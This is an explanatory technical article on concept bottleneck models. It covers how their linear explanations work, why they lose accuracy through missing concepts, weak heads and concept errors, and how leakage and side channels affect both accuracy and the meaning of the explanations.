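# The representation bottleneck in concept bottleneck models: recovering accuracy while keeping a linear explanation for each prediction

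## Concept bottleneck models and their linear explanations

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that classifies an input in two steps. It first assigns a score to each of a set of properties that people have chosen and named, such as "has a curved beak" or "has black wings". These properties are called concepts, and their scores are called concept scores. The model then predicts the label, such as the species of a bird, from the concept scores alone. A birdwatcher can read these scores and correct them if necessary, whereas the intermediate numbers in an ordinary image classifier have no agreed meaning.

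By 2009, before concept bottleneck models had that name, researchers had built face and animal recognisers on named attributes, but networks trained directly from pixels to labels soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the design with modern networks and gave it its usual form, ŷ = f(g(x)). Here x is the input, g is the concept encoder, which maps the input to one score per concept, and f is the task head, which maps the scores to the predicted label ŷ. To convert an existing network, they resize one layer to have one unit per concept and add a training loss that ties each unit to its concept. Training requires examples with both a label and concept annotations, but the trained model needs only the input.

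The restriction prevents the label predictor from using any information the concepts leave out, and these models are often less accurate than a black-box reference, a network of the same size trained on the label without a concept layer.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Independent training fits the encoder and the head separately. The encoder learns to predict the annotated concepts from the image, and the head learns to predict the label from the annotated concepts. At test time the head receives the encoder's output instead, which contains errors and intermediate values that were absent from the head's training data.

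Sequential training removes that mismatch by fitting the encoder first, in the same way, and then fitting the head on the encoder's predictions. The head can therefore adapt to concepts that the encoder predicts badly.

Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising a single quantity:

task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

The weight λ sets how heavily joint training penalizes concept errors relative to label errors. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier that ignores the concept labels, and as λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues searched for the value that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, and chose 0.01 for bird photographs and 1 for grading arthritis in knee X-rays. The two settings are closer than these values suggest because λ multiplies the loss of every concept.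 The total weight on the average concept loss is about 1.1 for the 112 bird concepts and 10 for the ten knee concepts.

On the birds, joint training gave a species error of 19.9%, compared with 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential training and 17.5% for the black-box reference. Concept error was similar across the three methods, at 3.1% for joint training and 3.4% for the other two. Joint training lowers species error because the label loss also updates the encoder and adjusts the concept scores, but this can make the scores represent the concepts less accurately. This happened when Koh and colleagues lowered λ to 0.01 on the knee X-rays, and replacing the scores with the true concept values then made the predicted grades slightly worse.

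A concept score can be soft or hard. A soft score is either a probability between 0 and 1 or the logit, the unbounded number that a sigmoid function converts into that probability. A hard score is the probability rounded to 0 or 1. The choice matters because a soft score can carry more information than whether the concept is present.

### The linear readout

The head can be any function. For the knees, Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network, which makes it hard to see how the concepts determine the grade, even though every concept has a name. For the birds, they used a single linear layer, which has become the common choice. Barbiero (2026) notes in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* that most interpretability work combines concepts linearly.

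With k concepts, a linear head computes a total for each class i:

zᵢ = bᵢ + wᵢ₁c₁ + wᵢ₂c₂ + … + wᵢₖcₖ

Here cⱼ is the score of concept j, wᵢⱼ is the weight of that concept for class i, and bᵢ is a bias, a constant added regardless of the concept scores. The model predicts the class with the highest total. This form of prediction is a linear readout. Its explanation is the list of products wᵢⱼcⱼ, each of which is one concept's contribution. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) uses the same product to show which aspects of a restaurant review drive its predicted rating.

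Usually a user wants to know why the model chose one class over another, and for that the useful quantity is the margin between two totals:

zᵣ − zₛ = (bᵣ − bₛ) + Σⱼ (wᵣⱼ − wₛⱼ)cⱼ

The margin is again a sum with one term per concept, and it is safer to interpret than either total alone. Adding the same amount to a concept's weight in every class changes all the totals equally and leaves every prediction unchanged, so only the differences between classes' weights have a fixed meaning.

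For example, a model might have three concepts and two classes, crow and gull. For one photograph, the encoder outputs 0.9 for black wings, 0.2 for a white belly and 0.6 for a curved beak. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any linear head.

| | Score | Crow weight | Gull weight | Crow contribution | Gull contribution | Share of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 0.9 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.80 | −0.90 | 2.70 |
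| White belly | 0.2 | −1.5 | 2.0 | −0.30 | 0.40 | −0.70 |
| Curved beak | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Bias | | | | −0.20 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| Total | | | | 1.60 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

The model predicts crow by a margin of 1.20, which corresponds to a probability of about 77% if these are the only two classes. Black wings account for the decision, and everything else favours gull. The explanation should use contributions to the margin, because a list for crow alone would present the beak as evidence for a crow, even though the beak adds twice as much to gull as to crow. Rounding the scores to 1, 0 and 1 would give a margin of 2.0, so the hard version of this model predicts the same label with more apparent confidence.

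### Correcting a concept

A concept intervention replaces a predicted score with a corrected value and recomputes the label. Suppose a birdwatcher looks at the photograph and sees that the belly is clearly white. She sets that score to 1, which changes its contribution to the margin from −0.70 to −3.50. The margin falls to −1.60, so the model now predicts gull. The prediction changes at a belly score of about 0.54, which can be calculated from the readout before the intervention.

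In their knee experiments, Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the radiologists' annotations. Correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the typical grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. Corrections are harder when the head takes logits as input, because logits are unbounded and no particular value means "yes, the belly is white." Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values for yes and to the 5th for no. Giving the head probabilities instead made corrections work better, but raised the species error without corrections from 19.9% to 22.4%.

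In their experiments on the knee data, a linear head did about as well as the three-layer one before intervention but gained less from corrected concept scores, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a linear head. They could not explain why. An intervention also shows only how the model's prediction depends on a concept score, not what would happen if somebody changed the bird itself.

### Weights for every image and weights for one

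In the crow example, the model uses the same weights for every photograph. A user can audit these global weights before the model has classified anything. For the bird data, the model has 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights and 200 biases. That is a long list, but an ornithologist can go through the species she knows and check whether a white belly should count against a crow. She can also use the weights to work out how the model would treat images she has not seen. Two photographs with the same concept scores must get the same label, and raising the belly score by 0.1 always moves the margin by 0.35 towards gull.

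Other models use sample-dependent weights, which a network computes afresh for each input:

zᵢ = bᵢ(x) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(x)cⱼ

De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification*, predict both the weights and the bias in this way. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) says that a similar design keeps the interpretability of the standard model "locally". This is accurate, because for one photograph the list of contributions is as exact as before, and a user can check that it adds up and that the weights look sensible for that bird.

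She cannot apply this explanation to the next photograph. A second photograph with the same three scores might get a black-wings weight for crow of 0.5 instead of 2.0. The crow total would then drop to 0.25, below the gull's 0.40, and the label would change even though the concept scores had not. She could not predict this from the first explanation, and the second lists the new weight without the reason for it, which lies inside the network that produced the weight.

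A middle course is to give the model a fixed set of formulas and have it select one for each input. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, argue for a finite set because a user can inspect and validate all of it in finite time. The user still has to ask why the model chose a particular formula for a given image.

### Side channels and leakage

A side channel is any path by which information about the input reaches the label without passing through the concept scores. Koh and colleagues considered adding one to make up for missing concepts, but warned that it would undermine interventions. A direct path from image to label may also respond to the white belly, so correcting the belly score corrects only part of the belly's influence on the label. Sample-dependent weights are also side channels, since they carry information from the image into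 the sum.

A linear head does not by itself make an explanation meaningful. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) separates two properties that are often conflated as "interpretable": whether a person can read the formula, and whether its inputs mean anything to that person. In its hypothetical example, a model has one side-channel neuron that already encodes the label. The linear head is readable, but the explanation is a large weight on an unnamed number.

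Leakage is task information in concept scores, or in their vector counterparts, concept embeddings, that goes beyond what the named concepts mean. If the black-wings score tends to be 0.91 for crows and 0.83 for ravens, both values mean "black wings", but the head can use the difference to tell the species apart. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines task leakage as the case where a concept's representation has more mutual information with the label than the true concept has. Mutual information measures how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The paper argues that some task leakage is benign when the concept set is incomplete, and it counts side channels as a source of leakage. Keeping the two terms separate, as *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does, is more practical because a model with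 a declared side channel can legitimately beat the best accuracy that the true concepts allow, while a model presented as using only its concepts has a leak if it beats that accuracy.

### The datasets

Most of the evidence on images comes from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers marked each photograph for 312 visual attributes. The annotations are noisy, partly because similar attributes are hard to tell apart (one person may mark a belly as red and another as rufous), so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs are marked "black wings", every crow photograph gets that attribute. They then kept only the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. Most later work uses this version.

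After the vote, all photographs of a species share one list of concepts, including features that a particular photograph does not show, and the labels no longer record differences between males and females or between plumages. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the voted labels with the original marks and found that they agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. In nearly two thirds of the conflicts, the annotator had marked the feature present and the voted label marked it absent. The original marks may also contain errors, since a single worker annotated each image. But a model that recognises the species can get every voted label right without using the beak or the belly, so high concept accuracy on CUB is weak evidence that a score responds to the feature it is named after.

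Two other image datasets differ in whether the concepts determine the label. CelebA holds about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labeled with facial attributes such as blond hair or a beard. In Debot and Marra's experiments, the attributes used as concepts do not determine the label, which in one case is whether the person is young. MNIST-Addition shows two handwritten digits and asks for their sum. Its concepts are a sufficient concept set, meaning that their true values predict the label as well as the input does. If a model performs poorly on MNIST-Addition, either its encoder misreads the digits or its head cannot express the sum, since no concept is missing.

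Work on text repeatedly uses CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews annotated for food, service, ambiance and noise, from which a model predicts the overall rating. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* gives a toy example of such a review, in which the contribution of poor service lowers the predicted rating from 5 to 4.

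## What a small set of concept scores cannot express

A concept bottleneck model can be less accurate than a black-box reference even if its encoder predicts every concept correctly. The concepts may omit something the label depends on, or they may determine the label while the task head is too simple to compute it from them. Papers use almost the same word for both problems. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) describe limited "expressivity" when the concepts exclude relevant features, whereas De Santis and colleagues describe restricted "expressiveness" when the head has to use a single formula. Model builders need to distinguish the two problems because improving the head does not supply a missing concept.

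### When the concepts omit information

Suppose the encoder is perfect, so that the head receives the true concept vector c. The head must give the same answer, f(c), every time it receives the same c. That answer is right with probability P(y = f(c) | c), which cannot exceed the largest class probability given c. Averaging over all concept vectors gives a ceiling on accuracy:

accuracy = Σ P(c) · P(y = f(c) | c) ≤ Σ P(c) · max P(y | c)

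Both sums run over the concept vectors, and the maximum is over the classes. No head, linear or not, can exceed this ceiling, even if it chooses between classes at random. A head that picks the most common class for each vector reaches it.

In the following invented set of 100 photographs, crows and ravens share a concept vector.

| Black wings | White belly | Crows | Ravens | Gulls | Best guess | Correct |
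|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 0 | Crow | 30 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | Gull | 40 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | Gull | 6 |
| Total | | 34 | 20 | 46 | | 76 |

No head can exceed 76% accuracy here. The errors are also very uneven, since the best head misclassifies every raven. Neither more training data nor a larger network on top of the same two concepts would improve the results for ravens.

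Ravens have a wedge-shaped tail and crows do not, so adding "wedge-shaped tail" as a third concept would split the first row into 30 crows and 20 ravens and raise the ceiling to 96%. A new concept can never lower the ceiling, because the head does not have to use it, but many concepts would not raise it either. If half the crows and half the ravens in the first row had a glossy back, for example, splitting the row by that concept would still leave "crow" as the best guess in both groups.

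A ceiling below 100% does not prove that the concepts leave out useful information, because the full photograph may not determine the label either. The ceiling should be compared with the same average computed from the full input, Σ P(x) · max P(y | x). On real data, both averages have to be estimated. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Measuring What Matters* by generating their data. They draw fictional robots with nine binary body parts and set the probability of each robot type given those parts, so they know the best attainable accuracy in advance.

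The lost accuracy is easy to calculate for the CUB bird data, because the majority-voted concepts lose information only where two species have identical concept lists. With 200 equally common species, each such pair would lower the highest possible accuracy by half a percentage point.

Hard scores also limit how many labels a model can predict, and this limit can be calculated without data. With k concepts, each scored 0 or 1, the head can receive at most 2ᵏ different inputs, so it can output at most 2ᵏ different labels. With seven concepts, a model of 200 bird species could predict at most 128 of them, and its accuracy could not exceed 64% if the species were equally common. The model would need at least eight concepts, which allow 256 combinations, to cover every species. In practice it would need more, because nobody can choose which combinations of wing, belly and beak features occur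 in nature.

The ceiling in the table holds only if the scores carry no information beyond their concepts. Soft scores can exceed it because they can carry extra information, known as leakage, which may let a head tell crows from ravens without a tail concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) therefore describes rounding the scores as imposing an ad hoc bottleneck.

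Even rounded concept predictions can carry extra information, because the encoder's mistakes can help identify the label. Suppose an encoder wrongly gives every raven a white belly. The ravens then move to the third row of the table, where "raven" becomes the best guess, and the best accuracy rises from 76% to 90% although the concept predictions are worse. The limit of 2ᵏ labels still applies, because it depends only on how many different vectors the head can receive.

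### When the head is too weak

The simplest task that a linear head cannot solve is exclusive-or, in which the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. For example, one species might have males with a red crown and a plain breast, and females with a streaked breast and no red crown. In a second species, the males have both marks and the females have neither. The two marks together always determine the species, so no information is missing.

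With two classes, a linear head predicts the first species when the margin b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ is positive, where c₁ is the red crown and c₂ the streaked breast. To get all four cases right it would have to satisfy four conditions:

| Red crown | Streaked breast | Species | Required margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Second | b < 0 |
| 1 | 0 | First | b + w₁ > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | First | b + w₂ > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Second | b + w₁ + w₂ < 0 |

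Adding the two middle conditions gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ > 0, and adding the outer two gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ < 0. No choice of weights and bias satisfies both, so a linear head gets at most three of the four cases right. Weights of 1 and a bias of −0.5 get three right and misclassify only birds that have both marks. If the four cases are equally common, the best linear head reaches 75% accuracy, while the concepts allow 100%. Exclusive-or is also used to test models that compute their weights from concept embeddings.

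The difficulty is that each species covers two concept vectors at opposite corners of a square. When every class has a single vector of its own, a linear head can always separate the classes. One such head gives each class a weight of +1 for every concept it has, a weight of −1 for every concept it lacks, and a bias of minus the number of concepts it has. A class's score is then minus the number of concepts on which it and the bird disagree. The class that matches the bird exactly scores 0, and every other class scores −1 or less.

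In CUB, voting gives each species a single concept vector, so a linear head given the true voted concepts can reach the same ceiling as any other head. But the vote also removes differences between males and females, and this kind of variation can produce an exclusive-or. A linear head that does well on CUB may therefore do worse on data where one class takes several forms.

A linear head can express some rules that involve many concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues also built a benchmark in which a model checks Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A board is valid only if all 27 are correct, and a linear head can express this by adding the scores and testing whether the sum exceeds 26.5. Encoder error makes the task difficult, because a single wrong concept score is enough to reject a valid board. If each hard score is wrong 1% of the time, independently of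 the others, the model rejects about 24% of valid boards. The obvious remedy is a better encoder, rather than a new concept or a richer head.

The way a model turns totals into a prediction can also decide whether a linear head suffices. MNIST-Addition, the task of adding two handwritten digits, shows this well. Suppose the concepts state which digit appears in each image. The sum S of the digits is then itself a linear function of the concept scores. Give each possible answer s, from 0 to 18, the total

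zₛ = s·S − s²/2

This expression is linear in the concepts. It equals S²/2 − (S − s)²/2, so it is largest when s = S. A linear head that picks the highest-scoring of the 19 possible totals can therefore add perfectly, but a head that tests each total separately against a threshold cannot. For the total 9, it would have to accept 0 + 9 and 9 + 0 while rejecting 0 + 0 and 9 + 9, which is the exclusive-or problem again.

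Debot and Marra found that their models with linear heads were very inaccurate on MNIST-Addition without a side channel. They define a prediction by thresholding probabilities, so their models would be among those that cannot add. Their result is good evidence that a head can fail even when the concepts are sufficient, but it does not show that every linear head fails at addition.

### How few dimensions the class totals have

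A linear head also restricts the class totals jointly. The totals are z = Wc + b, where c holds the k concept scores and W has one row per class and one column per concept. Since z is always b plus a weighted sum of the k columns of W, it lies in an affine subspace (a flat surface that need not pass through the origin) of dimension at most k. Adding the same amount to every total changes no prediction, so with m classes only m − 1 dimensions matter, and the restriction takes effect when k is smaller than m − 1. This is the case for the usual bird model, which has 112 concepts and 200 species.

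Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, studied the consequences in language and translation models, where a linear layer maps a few hundred features to a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words and word pieces. They show that with four classes and two features, only 12 of the 24 possible rankings of the classes can occur. A class can never come first if its weights are a weighted average of other classes' weights and its bias is no higher than the same average of their biases. Its total is then never above the same average of their totals, and so never above the largest of them.

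Grivas and colleagues found that such classes were rare. Of the 150 public models they checked, 13 had words that could never come first, mostly infrequent or noisy vocabulary items. Those models had at least 256 features, though, so the result is weak evidence about a model with a dozen concepts. They also point out that with a bias term, a class may come first only for inputs outside the range that the network produces. This can easily happen in a bottleneck model, because concept probabilities stay between 0 and 1. A builder can check each class with a linear programme, which either finds scores for which the class comes first or proves that none exist.

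A low dimension does not necessarily reduce the accuracy of the top prediction. Eight concepts are enough to give each of 200 species a distinct vector. The head that counts disagreements will then identify every species from its true concepts, even though its 200 totals vary in only eight dimensions. The low dimension does restrict how the species below the top prediction can be ranked.

With the same head and four species, one for each combination of two marks, the totals for "neither mark" and "both marks" always add up to −2, and so do the totals for the other two species. If the bird in a blurred photograph seems to have either both marks or neither, the head therefore cannot rank those two species above the other two. This restriction matters more to a user who relies on the probabilities or a shortlist of likely species than to one who only wants the top answer.

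### Why the remedies differ

A linear head can compute exclusive-or if the product c₁c₂ is added as a third term, because c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂ equals 1 when exactly one concept is present and 0 otherwise. The explanation is still a readable sum, with one line for having both concepts. Adding products can make the list much longer, though. The 112 bird concepts form 6,216 pairs, and some rules need products of three or more concepts. Using a neural network as the head avoids choosing the products by hand, but it no longer provides a list of contributions.

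The crows and ravens in the first row of the earlier table have the same concept vector, so their products of concepts are also the same, and any network that receives only that vector gives them the same output. Separating them requires a new concept or a side channel.

A side channel can improve accuracy by compensating for a weak head, even when the concepts already contain all the information the task needs. Debot and Marra use exclusive-or to explain how. One unnamed neuron in the side channel can encode "the first concept without the second" and another "the second without the first", so the linear layer only has to add them. Accuracy rises to 100%, although the side channel supplies no information that was missing from the concepts. Giving the linear layer the product of the two concepts as a named input would have solved the same problem without putting unnamed quantities into the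 explanation. An improvement from a side channel therefore shows that the original model was limited, but not whether the concepts or the head limited it.

### What missing concepts cost

When concepts really are missing, Parisini and colleagues give a formula for the loss in a simplified setting. Each example has some known concepts, which the model may use, and some unknown ones, all drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The label depends on whether a weighted sum of all the concepts, plus noise, is positive. The best prediction from the known concepts is the sign of the sum's expected value, and its accuracy is

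1/2 + (1/π) · arctan √(V₁ / V₂)

Here V₁ is the variance of the part of the sum that the known concepts predict, and V₂ is the variance of the rest. If the known and unknown concepts are independent and contribute equally, and there is no noise, the best possible accuracy is 75%. If the known concepts account for 90% of the variance, the best possible accuracy is still only about 90%, and 95% accuracy requires them to account for almost 98%.

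When a known concept is correlated with an unknown one, its best weight is the weight it would have if both were included, plus a share of the unknown concept's weight. For example, if a model had no concept for the tail that distinguishes ravens from crows, but ravens also tended to have larger beaks, the beak concept's weight would include part of the tail's weight. The beak's contribution would be calculated correctly and would help prediction, but a reader would overestimate how much the beak itself matters.

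Parisini and colleagues are most interested in what they call frustrating concepts, which are unknown concepts that contradict the relations among known ones. They give the example of a traveller who knows only the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other, but going down into the ocean brings both closer, which the traveller can't make sense of without the concept of depth.

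They tested the effect on 600 synthetic datasets with 50 concepts, 10 to 40 of them known, and varied how strongly the task depended on the unknown ones. The black-box network scored about 94% throughout. The bottleneck model averaged 78% when the unknown concepts were independent of the known ones, 72% when they reinforced the relations among the known ones, and 70% when they contradicted them.

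The large gap to the black-box network fits the theory, but missing information does not as easily explain the differences between the three bottleneck results. Correlation with the known concepts makes part of the unknown signal recoverable, which by itself should raise the best achievable performance, yet both correlated settings did worse than the independent one. Concept errors were also about 20 to 30 times larger in those settings, so the trained models probably performed below the best they could have achieved. Contradiction itself accounts for only about two points.

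Their results on real data are similar but weaker. To distinguish gulls from terns in CUB photographs, they first used two concepts, white upperparts and a gull-like shape. Adding a solid wing pattern raised mean accuracy from 64% to 76%. A third concept also raised the mean accuracy of a model that detects sarcastic headlines, from 73% to 81%. Neither gain was statistically significant at the 5% level over their ten data splits.

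### Why a larger concept set is not always better

With true concept values and unlimited data, extra concepts can only help, but with limited data the weights they add to the head can be hard to estimate. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, analyse this trade-off for models built on CLIP, a network that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space. They treat each concept as a direction in that space and assume that the target is an exact linear function of the image vector. They measure what a concept set leaves out by ε, the squared length of the part of the target's weight vector that no combination of the concept directions can reproduce.

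Their main theorem gives the expected squared error as the sum of two terms. One falls as the concept set gets smaller, and the other is proportional to ε and matters more as the number of training examples grows. The exact formula is not reliable because the proof splits the pseudoinverse of a matrix product into two pseudoinverses, which is not valid in general. For example, if ε is zero and there are at least as many varied examples as concepts, fitting the weights recovers the target exactly, so the error should be zero, but the formula gives a positive number.

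The trade-off does not depend on the faulty step. Under their assumptions, no amount of data can bring the error below ε, and a head with fewer weights needs fewer examples to fit them. Their experiments show the same trade-off. They trained linear heads on sets of 20, 30 and 50 concepts, using between 40 and 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The smaller concept sets did better with few images, and the larger ones did better with many. Someone building a model with a few dozen labelled examples may therefore do better to leave out a relevant concept until there is more data.

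Omitting information can even help when the data change after training. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar trained classifiers on photographs in which most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors. Their concept models, which excluded concepts describing the surroundings, outperformed classifiers that used the full CLIP vectors, and the advantage grew as the training data became more unbalanced. Information about the surroundings would have helped on photographs like those in the training set, but it caused errors in the full-vector classifiers when the mix of animals and settings changed.

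## Measuring which limit costs accuracy on a given dataset

A builder can measure how much each limit reduces accuracy by training a few models on the same data and comparing their test accuracies. Both the training and test images need concept annotations. The comparison separates the accuracy lost to missing information, to a weak head, and to wrongly predicted concepts.

### Five accuracies

The black-box reference shows what accuracy a network can achieve from the images. A nonlinear head, such as a small neural network, trained on the true concepts estimates the highest accuracy the concepts allow. A linear head trained on the same true concepts shows how much of that accuracy a linear readout can achieve. The builder then feeds the encoder's hard scores to this linear head without retraining it. The last model is an ordinary concept model with soft scores and its own linear head. The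 accuracies below are invented.

| Model | Input to the head | Accuracy | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box reference | No concepts | 90% | |
| Nonlinear head | True concepts | 82% | −8: missing information |
| Linear head | True concepts | 77% | −5: weak head |
| Same linear head | Hard scores | 70% | −7: concept errors |
| New linear head | Soft scores | 87% | +17: soft scores |

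The model with hard scores is 20 points less accurate than the reference. Missing information accounts for 8 of those points, the linear head for 5 and concept errors for 7. The soft model is only 3 points less accurate than the reference, and 5 points more accurate than the best head that received the true concepts. At least 5 points of its accuracy must therefore come from information that the concepts do not contain.

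The linear head has to stay fixed when it receives the hard scores, because a retrained head can compensate for wrong concepts. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, using synthetic images of single objects that vary in shape, colour and texture. They trained one concept encoder on very different pictures, and its concept predictions were only 77% accurate on the object images. A head trained on its scores still classified almost every image correctly. When they instead applied the true concept-to-label rule to the same scores, classification accuracy fell to 21%.

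The split also depends on the order of the comparisons. The table measures how much accuracy the linear head loses on true concepts, but the head may lose more or less on predicted ones. Training a nonlinear head on the hard scores as well would show whether replacing the linear head helps in the model that people will use.

### When the differences mislead

Small differences in accuracy may be due to chance. Suppose two heads classify the same 1,000 images, and only the first is right on 60 of them, while only the second is right on another 40. The first head is then two percentage points more accurate, with a standard error of about one point. Retraining with different random seeds shows how much the results also vary between training runs.

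Limited training data can also make the nonlinear head's accuracy a poor estimate of the ceiling. With many concepts, most test images may have a combination of concepts that never occurred in training, and a flexible head may then do worse than a linear one. A nonlinear head could in principle copy the linear head, so if the measured accuracy loss from using the linear head is negative, the nonlinear head needs more data or stronger regularisation.

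The reference network may also be too weak, because it learns without the concept annotations given to the concept model. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that a sequentially trained concept model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. They also trained a network that predicts the concepts as a side task but does not use them to predict the label. On the birds, the side task lowered the species error from 17.5% to 16.2%, which widens the gap to their joint concept model from 2.4 points to 3.7. Such a network is the fairer reference for measuring how much accuracy the bottleneck itself loses.

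Annotation errors can look like missing information. If one concept fully determines a two-way label, but annotators get that concept wrong at random in 10% of the images, both heads trained on "true" concepts will score about 90%. A builder could take the missing 10 points as a sign that another concept is needed, although better annotation would recover them. The same errors may affect the encoder much less. Schmalwasser and colleagues randomly changed a quarter of the concept training labels in the synthetic images, and the encoder still predicted the true concepts with 98% accuracy because the errors largely averaged out.

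The usual bird annotations cause the opposite problem. The majority vote gives every photograph of a species the same concepts, so both heads reach 100% on the voted concepts unless some species share a concept list. All of the lost accuracy then appears to come from concept errors, even though each photograph's own annotations identify the species only about 37% of the time. With an average concept error of 3.4%, the encoder gets nearly four of the 112 voted concepts wrong per bird, but we can't tell from the comparison whether those concepts were visible in the photograph.

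### Why a small gap does not prove that the concepts suffice

Koh and colleagues described their concept models as comparable in accuracy to standard networks. On the knee X-rays, the joint model had a slightly smaller typical error than the standard network, 0.418 against 0.441 on the scale from 0 to 3. But these models gave the head soft scores, which can carry much more information than the concepts, so their accuracy doesn't show that the concepts contain nearly everything the label depends on.

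Margeloiu and colleagues drew attention to this leakage in 2021. They suggested that joint training encourages task information to enter the scores, and that training the encoder without the task labels would reduce the leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) then showed that leakage also occurs when the encoder is trained without those labels.

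In one experiment, a model had to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", after every four and five had been removed from the data. Neither concept applied to any image, so they could not help and accuracy should have been 50%, but a head trained on the encoder's probabilities for these concepts reached 69%. Those probabilities depend on how far an image lies from the boundary at which the encoder would change its answer, and this distance varies with the rest of the image. The "is a four" scores largely followed the main direction in which the images differ, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

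Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues imitates an incomplete concept set. Three independent concepts are each present half the time, and the label is positive if at least two are present, but the model has annotations for only two of the three. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, counting ties as half. Half of the positive examples have both known concepts, half of the negative examples have neither, and the rest of each group have exactly one. The known concepts therefore fail to separate a positive example from a negative one only when both have exactly one, which happens in a quarter of pairs, so the best possible AUC is 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875.

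A network trained on the two true concepts reached exactly that value. The jointly trained concept model reached 0.999, and each of its two soft scores also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. The joint model's result alone would not have shown that one of the three concepts was missing.

This leakage also distorts the explanation. In the true rule all three concepts count equally, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that the learned head gave one of them too much importance. They also tried adding an unlabelled unit to hold the missing concept, but it did not reliably represent that concept, and the two named scores still carried information about other concepts.

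Rounding the scores removes most of this. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested two synthetic datasets whose concepts were unrelated to the label. Soft scores still gave high accuracy, and rounding them lowered it to about 50%, as expected for unrelated concepts.

But hard scores can still leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts, each defined by a random boundary in the input space, captured more about handwritten digits than they expected. Twenty yes/no concepts have over a million possible combinations of values, enough to locate an image quite precisely. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns that hard models can leak through irrelevant concepts.

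### What the gap between soft and hard scores means

Leakage does not explain the whole advantage of soft scores. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) give two reasons why hard models do worse. One is that the concepts may be insufficient. Soft scores then help by leaking, as when slightly different black-wings scores separate crows from ravens.

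The other reason is that most encoders predict each concept separately and so ignore which concepts occur together. Suppose the data contain only foxes and lizards, so that every animal has either fur or scales. For a blurred photograph, the encoder might give each concept a probability of 0.5. The hard model of Havasi and colleagues averages the head's predictions over concept combinations drawn from these probabilities. If it draws the two concepts independently, a quarter of the combinations have both fur and scales and another quarter have neither. No animal in the data fits these combinations, so the head has no useful training for them. With soft scores, the head can learn that two scores of 0.5 mean the animal has either fur or scales.

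To fix this, Havasi and colleagues predict the concepts one after another, giving the encoder its earlier predictions. After sampling "fur", the encoder can assign "scales" a very low probability. This recovers some of the accuracy that soft scores provide without letting the encoder pass hidden values to the head.

Comparing the soft model with the nonlinear head on true concepts helps to distinguish the two explanations. If the soft model is more accurate than that head, as in the invented example, its concept scores must contain information that the true concepts don't. If it is less accurate, its advantage over hard scores could come from leakage, better use of uncertainty, or both.

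Havasi and colleagues also propose a completeness score, which measures missing information directly:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

The numerator is the information the concepts give about the label, and the denominator is the information the concepts and the image give about it together. If C = 1, the concepts are sufficient. In the earlier example of 100 crows, ravens and gulls, the labels have an uncertainty of 1.51 bits, and knowing whether a bird has black wings and a white belly removes 0.93 bits. If the photographs determine the species, C is about 0.61. Adding the concept "wedge-shaped tail" raises C to 0.94. On real data, Havasi and colleagues estimate C by comparing a model's predictions with and without a side channel, so the estimate depends on how well they train that model.

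### When the encoder and the head are both linear

Many recent concept models compute the concept scores as a linear function of features from a large pretrained image network. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that such a model need not depend on its concepts at all. If h is the vector of image features, the encoder computes W₁h and the head computes W₂W₁h. The product W₂W₁ is a single matrix, so the model is an ordinary linear classifier on the features. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem.

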